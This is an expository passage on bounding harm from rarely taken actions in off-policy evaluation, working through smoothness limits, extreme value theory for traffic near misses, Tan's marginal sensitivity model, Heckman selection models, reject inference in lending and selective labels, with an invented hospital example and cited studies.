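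### Thresholds beyond the record

Suppose patients with risk scores of 1 and 2 clear the drug through their kidneys, but in patients with a score of 3 the kidneys are too weak and the drug builds up to a toxic level. The injury rates might then be 1%, 3% and 40%, and the hospital's record would look exactly the same. The true harm rate would be 5.5%, well above the 2.0% and 2.3% that the two smoothness limits allow.

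An analyst can refute a smoothness limit by finding two treated groups whose rates differ by too much. The jump from 1% to 3% appears to rule out a limit of 1 point per step, but the evidence is weak. With only nine injuries in the medium-risk group, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from almost zero to about 4 points. A larger record would let the analyst settle what happens between scores 1 and 2, but not between 2 and 3. Khan and colleagues suggest taking the steepest slope in the overlap region as a minimum for L, and they warn that the outcome may be much less smooth outside that region. A sudden change is especially likely where the demonstrators stopped on purpose. If doctors withhold a drug below a certain level of kidney function, they may have chosen that level because the danger rises sharply there.

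The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of L. If the hospital had scored its groups 1, 2 and 5, a limit of 2 points per unit would allow h to reach 9% instead of 5%. The record gives no reason to prefer either scoring. With dozens of characteristics, most people are far from everyone else on almost any measure, so the bounds become loose. With characteristics such as blood type, the average outcome may change abruptly between categories, and only a large L would be safe.

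Ruling out rare disasters requires a very small L. Suppose the untreated patients are 0.1 away from the nearest treated ones, and the hospital needs to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of them would suffer a fatal reaction. Even if no treated patient could ever have such a reaction, L would have to be below 0.001. To justify that value, someone would have to know that the risk of death barely changes between the treated patients and the untreated ones, and with that knowledge they would have little need for the bounds.

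### A pre-trial risk score in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this kind of extrapolation to look for improvements to the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use to help decide whether to release people awaiting trial. One part of the system flags people who appear likely to commit a new violent crime. It adds up points for a current violent offence, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and flags everyone with four points or more. Because this rule is fixed, there is no overlap between the scores of people who are flagged and those who are not.

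The records come from a field experiment in which one judge handled 1,891 cases and saw the assessment in 948 of them, chosen at random. New violent criminal activity followed in 109 cases. By comparing cases with and without the assessment, Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the effect of showing the judge a flag for people with four or more points, and of showing "no flag" for people with fewer. To evaluate a different rule, they had to extrapolate each effect to people on the other side of the four-point threshold.

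They first kept the point system and looked for a better threshold, assuming that each effect changes gradually with the number of points. They limited the change per point to three times the largest change they had seen between neighbouring totals. This gave limits of 0.047 for the effect of "no flag" and 1.3 for the effect of a flag. Both effects are changes in the probability of avoiding a violent crime and can't go below −1 or above 1, so a limit of 1.3 per point restricts almost nothing. That limit is so large because the estimated effect of a flag jumped between five and six points. They could therefore learn something from the record about leaving flagged people unflagged, but practically nothing about flagging more people.

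Ben-Michael and colleagues then chose the threshold with the best worst-case result, keeping the existing one unless a change was safe at an 80% confidence level. Their choice depended on how much worse they rated a violent crime than a flag, which can lead to needless detention. When they rated the crime between 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, the learned rule flagged only people with six points, and the number of flags fell by 95%. At 11 times or more, the rule kept the existing threshold of four.

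The 95% reduction is weak evidence that most of the flags were useless. The method weighed a known penalty for each flag against a benefit that could barely be estimated from the records, so it rejected the flag whenever the penalty for a crime was low enough. Likewise, the return to the old threshold at higher penalties for crime doesn't show that flagging fewer people would be dangerous, only that the records were too limited to rule that out.

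Changing the points for each risk factor required a different assumption about shape. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared four classes of model. Two described the outcome itself, and two described the effect of the assessment. Each pair had an additive model, which summed the contributions of the risk factors, and an interaction model, which also allowed pairs of factors to interact. With unlimited data, the additive models would leave no range of possible values, because no single factor triggers the flag and so every factor occurs among both flagged and unflagged people. But most pairs of factors always trigger the flag, and both interaction models left over 75% of the maximum possible uncertainty even before allowing for sampling error. Only 28 cases had a combination of characteristics for which the interaction model of effects could be estimated both with and without the flag.

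They still used the additive model of effects. A threshold effect would break this assumption, for example if a pending charge mattered only for people with a violent record. When a violent crime was treated as equally bad as a flag, the learned system gave no weight to earlier violent convictions. As violent crime was treated as worse, the weights moved back towards the old ones, and when it was treated as five times as bad as a flag, the learned system was identical to the existing one.

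The last part of their analysis concerned the table that turns two other scores, for missing court and for committing any new crime, into a recommendation. The table recommends cash bail if either score is 5 or 6, and otherwise release on a signed promise to return. Since people with a score of 5 or 6 never got the lenient recommendation, even the additive model could not estimate its effect on them. The records could support only harsher rules, and the evidence for those was very thin, with only three people with a new-crime score of 3 recommended for cash bail. With any allowance for sampling error, the method kept the existing table unless a violent crime was counted as no worse than a bail recommendation.

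*Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024), a later paper from the same group, replaces the fixed limits with a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers likely before seeing the data. The paper re-examines another system of fixed rules, which the US military used in the Vietnam War to score the security of each region. The learned version rates most regions as more secure and gives less weight to military factors. A prior can favour gradual change without forbidding a jump, and it is easier to use with complicated rules. But where the record has no overlap, the conclusions depend on the prior much as the bounds depend on L.

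### Extrapolating from near misses

Traffic engineers have a different way to estimate harm that rarely appears in their records. A single intersection may have only one or two crashes a year, but a camera there can film hundreds of near misses in a day. Engineers measure how close each one came, often by *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. In a crash, this time reaches zero. Engineers use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a data set, to extrapolate from the near misses and estimate how often crashes happen.

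One common version keeps only encounters with a time to collision below some threshold of c seconds. For a high enough standard of closeness, theory says that the remaining values approximately follow a particular family of curves, called generalised Pareto distributions. The estimated probability that such an encounter ends in a crash is

(1 + ξ × c / σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes how spread out the close encounters are and ξ describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−c/σ). When ξ is negative, the tail stops at some finite point, and if it stops before the time to collision reaches zero, the estimated number of crashes is zero.

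The shape matters enormously. Suppose a camera films 100 encounters a week with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3.

| Shape ξ | Expected encounters below 1 second, out of 100 | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 35 |
| −0.1 | 16 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 13 | 0 |

Nobody could reliably distinguish 19 from 16 or 13 with a week of filming, yet the predictions range from about one crash every ten days to none.

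Engineers can at least check these predictions against real crashes. Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024) did so in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*. They filmed three intersections in Queensland, Australia, for four weekdays each and used software to extract 2,772 to 3,829 rear-end conflicts per site. They fitted a related family of curves to the closest encounter in each traffic-light cycle.

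| Intersection | Predicted crashes in five years | 95% interval for the prediction | Observed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 4.7 | 0 to 31.7 | 6 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 10.4 | 0 to 30.9 | 16 |
| Logan–Kessels | 6.0 | 0 to 29.6 | 9 |

Hussain and colleagues call this a close match, and it is impressive for four days of filming. The method ranked the intersections in the right order, and each prediction fell within the range of chance variation in the observed crashes. But all three predictions were too low, by about a third in total. The prediction intervals also run from zero to about 30 crashes, so without the police records nobody could have told whether these intersections were extremely safe or several times as dangerous as they turned out to be.

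Other checks have gone worse. *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (2025) covers nine sites with 36 observed crashes in five years. One method of calculating the risk predicted 388,392 crashes, while a modified formula came much closer. An error that large is obvious even without crash records, but if the first method had predicted 300 crashes, we could have found the error only by comparing the prediction with the real count.

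Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) used simulation instead of filming in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*. They simulated five intersections in Leeds, England, with a driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic, and applied extreme value theory to the simulated near misses. When they analysed each of five simulated hours separately and averaged the results, the predictions for all five intersections were within the 95% intervals around the actual crash rates, but only three were when they pooled the hours. At one of the other two, the fitted tail ended about a quarter of a second short of a collision, so the method predicted no crashes where the police had recorded two in three years. The test was fairly lenient, since the actual rates came from only 17 crashes and had wide intervals.

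Counting the crashes in the same simulations gave far worse estimates. Three intersections had none in five simulated hours, as expected at a real rate of about one a year. But one had a single crash, equivalent to 1,752 a year, and another had 27, equivalent to 47,304 a year, when the true figure was under three. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained many near misses and hardly any crashes. Their driving model had learned from people who nearly always avoided collisions, so it could imitate near misses much better than crashes.

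According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), extreme value theory implicitly assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This assumption is about severity, whereas the Lipschitz condition in the hospital example is about differences between patients. In traffic, it means that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. That seems reasonable for a driver who follows too closely and brakes late. It is much less reasonable for a driver who has fallen asleep, because most near misses end well only if someone brakes or swerves, and a sleeping driver does neither. If near misses of this kind are rare compared with the crashes, the fitted tail will not account for those crashes, however many ordinary close calls the camera records.

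Engineers now apply the method to sensor data from automated vehicles. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes estimates of crash risk from near misses that such vehicles recorded on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. These estimates cover only the roads and conditions in which the vehicles drove. If an operator keeps its cars off the road in heavy fog, the record contains no near misses in heavy fog, and an analyst needs a second assumption to extend the estimates from clear weather to those conditions. The invented hospital has the same problem. Blood tests from the 3,300 patients who received the high dose might show how close some of them came to an injury, which would improve the estimates for low-risk and medium-risk patients. But the hospital has no such tests for high-risk patients, because it never gave them that dose.

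## When the demonstrators knew more than the record shows

Most of the bounds so far require that there be no hidden confounding within risk groups. Suppose instead that 2,100 of the 3,000 medium-risk patients look frail at the bedside and 900 look sturdy, and nobody records it. The doctors give the high dose to 75 of the frail patients and 225 of the sturdy ones. The dose injures nine of the frail patients and none of the sturdy ones.

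The record shows 300 doses and nine injuries, a rate of 3%. But all nine injuries were among the 75 frail patients who received the dose, a rate of 12%. If that rate holds for all 2,100 frail patients in the medium-risk group, giving everyone in the group the dose would injure 252 people, or 8.4% of the group. The recorded rate is lower because three-quarters of the patients who received the dose were sturdy, compared with 30% of the whole group. An analyst could easily correct for this if the record included frailty.

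Without that column, the analyst could go back to worst-case bounds, which run from 0.3% to 90.3% for the medium-risk group. *Sensitivity analysis* is a compromise in which the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded knowledge influenced the doctors' choices and works out which injury rates are possible within that limit.

### The marginal sensitivity model

A popular version comes from the statistician Zhiqiang Tan (2006), in *A Distributional Approach for Causal Inference Using Propensity Scores*. It uses odds, the probability that a patient receives the dose divided by the probability that the patient doesn't. For medium-risk patients the odds are 300 to 2,700, or 1 to 9. The *marginal sensitivity model* says that learning a patient's hidden characteristics would change these odds by at most a factor of Γ (gamma):

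1/Γ ≤ (odds given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds given the record alone) ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If it is 3, the odds for a medium-risk patient could be between 1:27 and 1:3, a probability of 3.6% to 25%. The frail and sturdy patients above are at these two extremes.

The limit on the odds of receiving the dose also applies to vulnerable patients, meaning those the dose would injure. Nine of them received it and were injured. If their odds of receiving it were 1 to 27, the dose would have injured another 243 patients who never received it. If their odds were 1 to 3, it would have injured another 27. So between 1% and 9% of the 2,700 undosed patients would have been injured, which is the recorded 3% divided or multiplied by Γ. Including the original nine, giving everyone the dose would have injured 36 to 252 of the 3,000 patients, or 1.2% to 8.4%.

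Tan derives the general result from Bayes's rule. Let p be the injury rate among the people who received the action and e the share of the group who received it. As long as p is below 1/(Γ + 1), which is 25% for a Γ of 3, the injury rate for the whole group lies between

p × (e + (1 − e)/Γ) and p × (e + (1 − e) × Γ).

*Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) presents the two bracketed expressions as limits on the weight each observed outcome can receive. For the medium-risk group, these limits are 0.4 and 2.8. The resulting bounds are *sharp*, meaning that no narrower range is valid under the same assumption.

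For low-risk patients, half of whom received the dose, a Γ of 3 widens the estimated injury rate from 1% to a range of 0.7% to 2.0%. The high-risk group could still have any injury rate, so the range for the whole hospital is 0.8% to 13.7%.

| Γ | Medium-risk group | Low-risk and medium-risk groups together | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.7% | 1.5% to 11.5% |
| 2 | 1.7% to 5.7% | 1.1% to 2.9% | 0.9% to 12.6% |
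| 3 | 1.2% to 8.4% | 0.8% to 4.1% | 0.8% to 13.7% |
| 10 | 0.6% to 27.3% | 0.6% to 12.8% | 0.5% to 21.5% |
| No limit | 0.3% to 90.3% | 0.4% to 63.8% | 0.4% to 67.4% |

These figures don't include sampling error, which Γ also magnifies. The 95% confidence interval for the recorded 3% extends up to 5.6%. Starting from 5.6%, a Γ of 3 would put the upper limit for the medium-risk group at 15.7%.

### Sharp bounds for costs and other amounts

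When the outcome is an amount, such as the cost of an injury, the worst case is harder to find. Dorn and Guo (2021) describe it in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*. Among patients with the same record, the dosed group under-represents the most expensive outcomes and over-represents the rest, both as much as Γ allows. With a Γ of 3, the quarter of dosed patients with the most expensive outcomes would stand for three-quarters of the undosed patients.

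This gives an upper bound on the average cost even if nobody knows the maximum possible cost, which worst-case bounds can't do. The bound depends on a strong assumption about the unseen costs, which *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) describes as similarity between the unseen and seen outcomes "up to some reweighting". Reweighting only changes how often the seen outcomes occur, so it can't account for a kind of disaster that never happens to treated patients.

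Dorn and Guo also prove that a widely used earlier method gives bounds that are too wide, however much data there is. In their example, half of people receive the treatment at every value of one recorded variable. The earlier method's bounds allow for only a third of people with low values and two-thirds of people with high values having been treated, which the record rules out. With a Γ of 2, the sharp range is −0.27 to 0.27. If the recorded variable has a standard deviation of 3, the earlier method's range is more than three times as wide. An analyst who used that method might call a finding fragile only because the bounds were too wide.

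Dorn and Guo show that a single check is enough to exclude every such contradiction, even though doing so seems to require infinitely many. The check uses an estimated percentile of the outcome for people with each set of characteristics. If that estimate is wrong, the bounds tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

### Why no value of Γ helps with untaken actions

The odds that a high-risk patient receives the dose are 0 to 1,000, and multiplying them by any Γ still gives zero. There is also no recorded injury rate p to put into the formula. Tan assumes that every patient has some chance of receiving either treatment, and Dorn and Guo make a similar assumption.

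Setting Γ to 1 still leaves the injury rate h unknown. The doctors' decisions about high-risk patients involve no hidden confounding, because they depend only on the recorded risk group. Sensitivity analysis can allow for distorted evidence about an action, but only when some evidence exists. At a Γ of 3, the hospital's range is 13 points wide, and the high-risk group accounts for 10 of them.

An analyst can narrow the range by assuming smoothness. If injury rates change by at most 2 percentage points from one risk group to the next and Γ is 3, the highest possible rates for the three groups are 2%, 4% and 6%, and the harm rate is between 0.8% and 3.0%. With the same smoothness limit and no hidden confounding, it was between 1.6% and 2.0%. The smoothness limit caps h, and Γ affects only the rates from which the analyst extrapolates.

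A hidden factor can also create a no-overlap region inside a group that seems well covered. Suppose 60 medium-risk patients have an allergy that the doctors always notice but never record, and the doctors always withhold the dose because of it. These patients' odds of receiving the dose are zero, so no finite Γ describes what the doctors do. If the dose injures only allergic patients, the record will never contain an injury, and the formula will give a harm rate of zero for every Γ, although the true rate for the group would be 2%. This failure is especially serious for anyone using the method to look for disasters, and it becomes more likely as demonstrators get better at spotting danger.

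### Choosing Γ

Critics can fairly object that the range depends on a number the analyst made up. The record doesn't reveal Γ, though it can sometimes offer clues about it if something unrelated to the patients' risk also influenced the doctors' choices. Tan calls judging which values are plausible "enormously difficult", because the meaning of Γ depends on what the record includes. If the invented hospital began recording frailty, a Γ of 3 would refer only to whatever else the doctors noticed.

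The usual reply is that the analyst doesn't have to pick a value and can report the Γ at which the conclusion reverses. Suppose the hospital considers giving the dose to low-risk and medium-risk patients only, and tolerates a harm rate of 3% among them. The upper limit reaches 3% at a Γ of about 2.1. The doctors can then discuss whether their bedside impressions could have doubled or halved a patient's odds. (In the frail-and-sturdy example they did more than that.)

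The direction of the influence matters too. With no hidden confounding, the lower limit on the harm rate is 1.5%, so a hospital that tolerates 1% could reject giving the dose to everyone. If the doctors gave the dose more readily to the patients it would injure, the limit falls to 1% at a Γ of 1.8, and the hospital could no longer reject the policy. If they were cautious and gave it less readily to those patients, the true rate is at least 1.5% and the hospital can reject the policy for any Γ.

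Doctors sometimes favour the patients at greatest risk, because those patients need help most. Tan re-examined the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter threaded into the heart within a day of admission to intensive care. After adjusting for 75 recorded characteristics, Tan estimated that 64.0% of patients would survive for 30 days with the procedure and 69.2% without it. The catheter seemed to be killing people, but doctors may have used it on patients who were sicker than their records showed.

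Tan concludes that hidden confounding with a Γ of 1.5 could account for all of the apparent harm. His results suggest that a Γ slightly above 1.2 would be enough, because at 1.2 survival could be as high as 66.9% with the catheter and as low as 67.2% without it. His bounds are conservative, and sharp bounds might require a somewhat larger Γ, but the evidence of harm is still weak.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum also uses the letter Γ in his model, but his Γ compares two people with identical records, whereas Tan's compares one person with everyone who shares that record. In the hospital, the odds for sturdy patients are three times the group's odds and nine times those for frail patients. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) proves that a limit of Γ in Tan's model implies a limit of Γ² in Rosenbaum's. Confusing the two could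 make a finding seem much more or much less robust than it is.

Analysts also compare Γ with the influence of factors they recorded. They re-estimate everyone's odds without one of those factors and see how much the odds change. Dorn and Guo did this in a study of 668 American craftsmen and labourers. Union members appeared to earn about 26% more than similar non-members, but unions may have attracted more skilled workers. The estimated effect remained positive and statistically significant at a Γ of 2. Leaving out whether a worker was Black changed the odds of membership by a factor of at most 1.4, and leaving out whether he was a labourer changed them by at most 1.9. Only leaving out whether he lived in the South changed anyone's odds by a factor of 2.

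Dorn and Guo take this as a sign that the finding is fairly robust. That seems reasonable if skill matters less to union membership than region does, but the comparison can't establish this, because nobody chose the recorded variables for being the most important.

The comparison can fail completely when demonstrators are cautious. If an analyst left risk group out of the invented hospital's record, every patient would appear to have odds of 3,300 to 6,700. Restoring it would change the odds by a factor of 2.0 for low-risk patients, 4.4 for medium-risk patients, and infinity for high-risk patients. If the doctors treated some unrecorded warning sign as seriously as they treat high risk, no finite benchmark would be large enough to account for it.

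*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) defines the sensitivity parameter as a limit on the ratio of unmeasured to measured confounding. The analyst still has to justify the choice of measured factors, but the confidence intervals account for errors in estimating their influence. Another criticism of Γ is that a few unusual people may determine its value, which can make the analysis too pessimistic. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) therefore limits the average influence of the hidden factor instead of the maximum. This may be a drawback for rare disasters, because the few patients whom the doctors were most determined to protect may be the ones who matter.

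In *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias*, Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel (2021) apply a similar odds limit to who gets into a data set. They suggest setting Γ to the largest change in the odds associated with one characteristic, such as age, whose distribution in the population of interest is known. When uncertainty is high, they recommend a large Γ and accept a more conservative policy.

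### Learning a policy despite hidden confounding

An analyst may want to find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding the policy that does best when hidden confounding is as damaging as a chosen Γ allows. The method calculates the sharp worst-case average outcome for each action in each situation, then weights it by the policy's probability of taking that action. Errors in the estimates used in this calculation would bias the result, so the method estimates the main part of that bias and subtracts it. Hess, Frauen and colleagues prove that in large samples, no comparable estimator of the bound has a lower variance.

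They compare it with a 2018 method by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, which minimises the worst-case loss relative to an existing policy. That method finds the worst case by ranking all patients on one scale and looking for a cut-off. A small error in the estimated probabilities can move the cut-off and change many patients' weights at once.

In the first experiment, a simulated coin flip influenced both the outcome and the choice between two actions but was not recorded. The table shows how much each learned policy improved on choosing at random, so higher is better.

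| True Γ | Better of two standard methods | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard methods, which ignore hidden confounding, became almost useless when it was strong. But the new method did worst of all at a Γ of 2, so its caution hurts its performance when hidden confounding is weak. Both methods that use Γ were also given its true value, which a real analyst wouldn't know. Hess and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the true value was 7 and the supplied value ranged from 1 to 100. Their method beat a standard one even at 100, while Kallus and Zhou's moved towards the existing policy as the supplied value grew.

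The second experiment used a randomised trial of aspirin, heparin, both or neither after a stroke. To create hidden confounding, Hess and colleagues deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. They tried to learn from what remained which treatment would keep each patient alive longest. With Γ set to 24, their method produced the best policy of any they tested.

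A Γ of 24 is strangely high. If the four treatment groups were equally large and half the patients had above-average blood pressure, the deletions would correspond to a Γ of only about 1.9, so the best setting probably did not measure the hidden confounding. The researchers could identify that setting only by checking against a randomised trial, which an analyst with just the altered records would not have.

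A third test combined real data on infants with simulated outcomes of home visits. The new method did best at a Γ of 1.6, where it improved on random choice by 3.05, compared with 2.19 for the better standard method. But it already improved on random choice by 2.42 at a Γ of 1, where it makes no allowance for hidden confounding, so part of its advantage must come from something else or be due to chance.

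Hess and colleagues also prove a guarantee for hospitals that already have a policy. If the estimated worst-case difference favours the new policy by more than a margin for sampling error, the new policy is very likely better on average, provided Γ is large enough. The proof covers single decisions, not sequences in which hidden factors can act at every step. It also requires every action to have a minimum probability in every situation, so the invented hospital could use the method only for its low-risk and medium-risk patients.

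## Modelling how the demonstrators chose

In sensitivity analysis, the analyst chooses how strong the hidden confounding might be. The economist James Heckman developed the *selection model*, which estimates that strength from the record. It jointly models the outcome and the process that determines whether anyone observes it. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied the method to women's labour supply, where researchers know what employed women earn but not what other women would earn if they took jobs.

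### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's model is designed for outcomes that are amounts, so suppose the invented hospital measures kidney damage in points instead of counting injuries. The *selection equation* describes the doctors' choice. It gives every patient a suitability score:

suitability = z + s,

where z is a weighted sum of the patient's recorded characteristics and s is everything else that influenced the doctors. A patient receives the high dose if the score is above zero. The *outcome equation* describes the damage each patient would suffer under the dose:

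damage = m + r,

where m is another weighted sum of recorded characteristics and r is everything else that affects the damage.

Heckman assumes that s and r are jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. The correlation is zero if the doctors' unrecorded impressions were unrelated to damage, and negative if those impressions led the doctors to favour patients whom the dose would harm least.

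Patients with a high s were more likely to receive the dose, so s is above average among those who did. Its average among dosed patients with the same z is the *inverse Mills ratio*:

λ = φ(z) / Φ(z),

where Φ(z) is the probability of receiving the dose and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The average damage among those patients is therefore m + ρσλ, while the average among all patients with the same record is m.

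*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) describes how to estimate the model in two steps. The analyst first fits the selection equation to all patients, dosed or not, and uses it to calculate λ for each dosed patient. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression on the dosed patients, treating λ as one more recorded characteristic. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates m. The "specification error" in Heckman's title is leaving λ out of this regression.

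### Rare actions and the assumed tail

The inverse Mills ratio is about 0.80 when patients have a 50% chance of receiving the dose, 1.75 when they have a 10% chance and 2.67 when they have a 1% chance. If σ is 10 points and ρ is −0.5, average damage among dosed patients is 4.0, 8.8 and 13.3 points below the average for all similar patients, respectively, so the correction is largest where the demonstrators hardly ever gave the dose.

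Those large corrections depend on assuming that s is normally distributed. When doctors dose 1% of a group, λ is the average of s among the most extreme 1% of patients, and nobody observes s. The table shows λ for other distributions of s with the same standard deviation.

| Distribution of s | 50% chance of the dose | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with no tails | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
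| Normal | 0.80 | 1.75 | 2.67 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, with heavy tails | 0.64 | 1.68 | 4.04 |

At a 10% chance, the choice of curve changes the correction by about a point in either direction at most. At a 1% chance, the correction could be 8.6, 13.3 or 20.2 points. (These figures assume that the average of r is still proportional to s.)

### Exclusion restrictions

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers use a version called the bivariate probit model. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) attribute it to Meng and Schmidt. The model replaces damage with an unobserved tendency towards injury, and a patient is injured if this tendency exceeds a threshold.

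In the hospital's medium-risk group, 300 of 3,000 patients received the dose and nine were injured. The injury rate for the whole group then depends on ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Injury rate if everyone in the group received the dose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| −0.1 | 4.5% |
| −0.3 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 21% |

Each row fits those 300 doses and nine injuries perfectly, so we cannot use these counts to choose between values of ρ, just as we could not use them to determine Γ.

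To estimate ρ, the analyst needs an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some variable changes the demonstrator's choice but affects the outcome in no other way. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. Suppose the hospital's pharmacy sometimes runs low on the drug, so doctors can dose only half as many medium-risk patients as usual. The patients who arrive on those days are no different from the others. If dosed patients do better when the drug is scarce, the doctors must be using what they see at the bedside to pick the safer patients, and the size of the improvement helps to show how well they pick them.

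Without an instrument, the same characteristics determine both z and m. Heckman's model can still produce an estimate, because λ curves slightly as z changes while m follows a straight line. But Mai and Wu point out that λ is roughly straight over a wide range. As the chance of receiving the dose rises from 2.3% to 50%, λ stays within about 0.06 of a straight line in z. Cautious demonstrators make many of their choices in this range. We then can't tell from the regression whether recorded damage changes with the risk score because sicker patients react differently or because doctors select more strictly among them.

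Mai and Wu cite a simulation in which ordinary regression on the biased sample did better than Heckman's correction when the correction had no valid exclusion restriction. They propose a program that chooses the excluded variables by searching for a set that predicts the observed outcomes well and gives a value of ρ within a range the user considers plausible. But accurate predictions for dosed patients don't show that an excluded variable has no effect on the outcome. The user also has to know roughly how strong the hidden confounding is, which the model was supposed to estimate.

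### Reject inference in lending

*Reject inference* methods use the loan applications a lender refused to help predict repayment for all applicants. Researchers can rarely check whether these methods work, because few lenders know whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Banasik and Crook had data from a lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone and recorded whom it would normally have refused. It would normally have accepted about two-thirds of applicants. A model trained only on those applicants predicted repayment among all applicants as well as a model trained on everyone, so reject inference had nothing to improve.

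The researchers therefore simulated stricter lenders. They built an acceptance score from the records of 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to sort 9,668 English and Welsh applicants into five equal bands. The strictest simulated lender accepted only the top band, where 10.8% defaulted, compared with 33.4% of all applicants. Worst-case bounds on the overall default rate, based on the top band alone, would have run from 2.2% to 82.2%.

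A model trained on the top band classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model trained on everyone. About two-thirds of this gap would have disappeared if the lender had known the overall default rate and moved its cut-off to match. The bivariate probit model didn't help, classifying 69.8% correctly, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary probit model without the correction. Its estimates of ρ for the four simulated lenders were between −0.01 and −0.10, and none was distinguishable from zero.

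Banasik and Crook conclude that the correction works only if the acceptance decision used a lot of relevant information that the new model lacks. The simulated lenders used a few such variables, including the time since an applicant's last court judgment for debt, but these apparently added little. The correction would also fail for a lender that followed its scorecard exactly. Such a lender's choices have no unexplained part s, so r has nothing to correlate with. This is true even if the scorecard used a variable that affects repayment and is no longer in the record.

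Another technique, augmentation, gives more weight to accepted applicants who had a low estimated chance of acceptance. For the strictest lender, 167 accepted applicants had to represent all 5,157 rejected ones in the training data, and accuracy fell to 69.2%. When Banasik and Crook combined augmentation with the bivariate probit model, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the estimate of ρ was −0.99, close to its minimum of −1.

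Kozodoi and colleagues compared similar methods using Monedo's randomly approved loans. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. This was 0.798 for a model that ignored rejected applicants, 0.803 for a two-step Heckman model and 0.744 for bivariate probit. Their own method, which assigns predicted outcomes to some rejected applicants and adds them to the training data, scored highest at 0.817.

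Heckman's model did much better in simulations where staff overrode the scorecard on the basis of a hidden characteristic. When staff overrode more than 20% of decisions, the model outperformed the new method. This fits Banasik and Crook's explanation, because the staff were using relevant hidden information that the lenders in Banasik and Crook's simulations lacked.

Most of these comparisons test how well a model ranks or classifies applicants, but a model can rank applicants well and still get the harm rate badly wrong. Kozodoi and colleagues also tried to predict the default rate that a new scorecard would produce. When they used only accepted applicants, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points. It fell to 1.3 points when they also drew random outcomes for rejected applicants, using probabilities from earlier credit scores. This improvement relied on those scores being reasonably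 informative about rejected applicants.

### Selective labels and lenient decision-makers

Computer scientists call the lenders' difficulty the *selective labels problem*, after the title of a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when the demonstrators' decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. In the paper's example, a judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether the defendant will fail to appear.

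Many courts and hospitals have several decision-makers, some more lenient than others. If cases are assigned to them at random, the decision-maker can serve as an instrumental variable. A lenient judge might have released a defendant whom a strict judge detained, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes for people like that defendant.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), used this idea in a comparison called *contraction*. The analyst starts with the people a lenient judge released and uses an algorithm to detain the riskiest of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The outcomes of everyone still free are on record, so the analyst can compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's.

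Contraction can evaluate only policies stricter than the most lenient decision-maker. The hospital wants to evaluate giving the dose to everyone, which is more lenient than anything its clinicians do, so it needs bounds or extrapolation.

### Strict and lenient clinicians

Suppose the hospital assigns its 6,000 low-risk patients at random to strict or lenient clinicians. The overall totals are the same as before.

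| Clinicians | Patients | Received the high dose | Injuries | Injury rate among those dosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,000 | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 3,000 | 2,400 | 27 | 1.1% |
| All | 6,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |

Without the clinicians' identities, worst-case bounds put the injury rate for the low-risk group between 0.5% and 50.5%. The range is 0.1% to 80.1% for the strict clinicians' patients, because 80% of their outcomes under the dose are missing, and 0.9% to 20.9% for the lenient clinicians' patients. Random assignment makes the two sets of patients alike, apart from sampling error, so the true rate must lie in both ranges. The lenient clinicians' range is entirely inside the strict clinicians' range, so it gives the bounds for the whole low-risk group.

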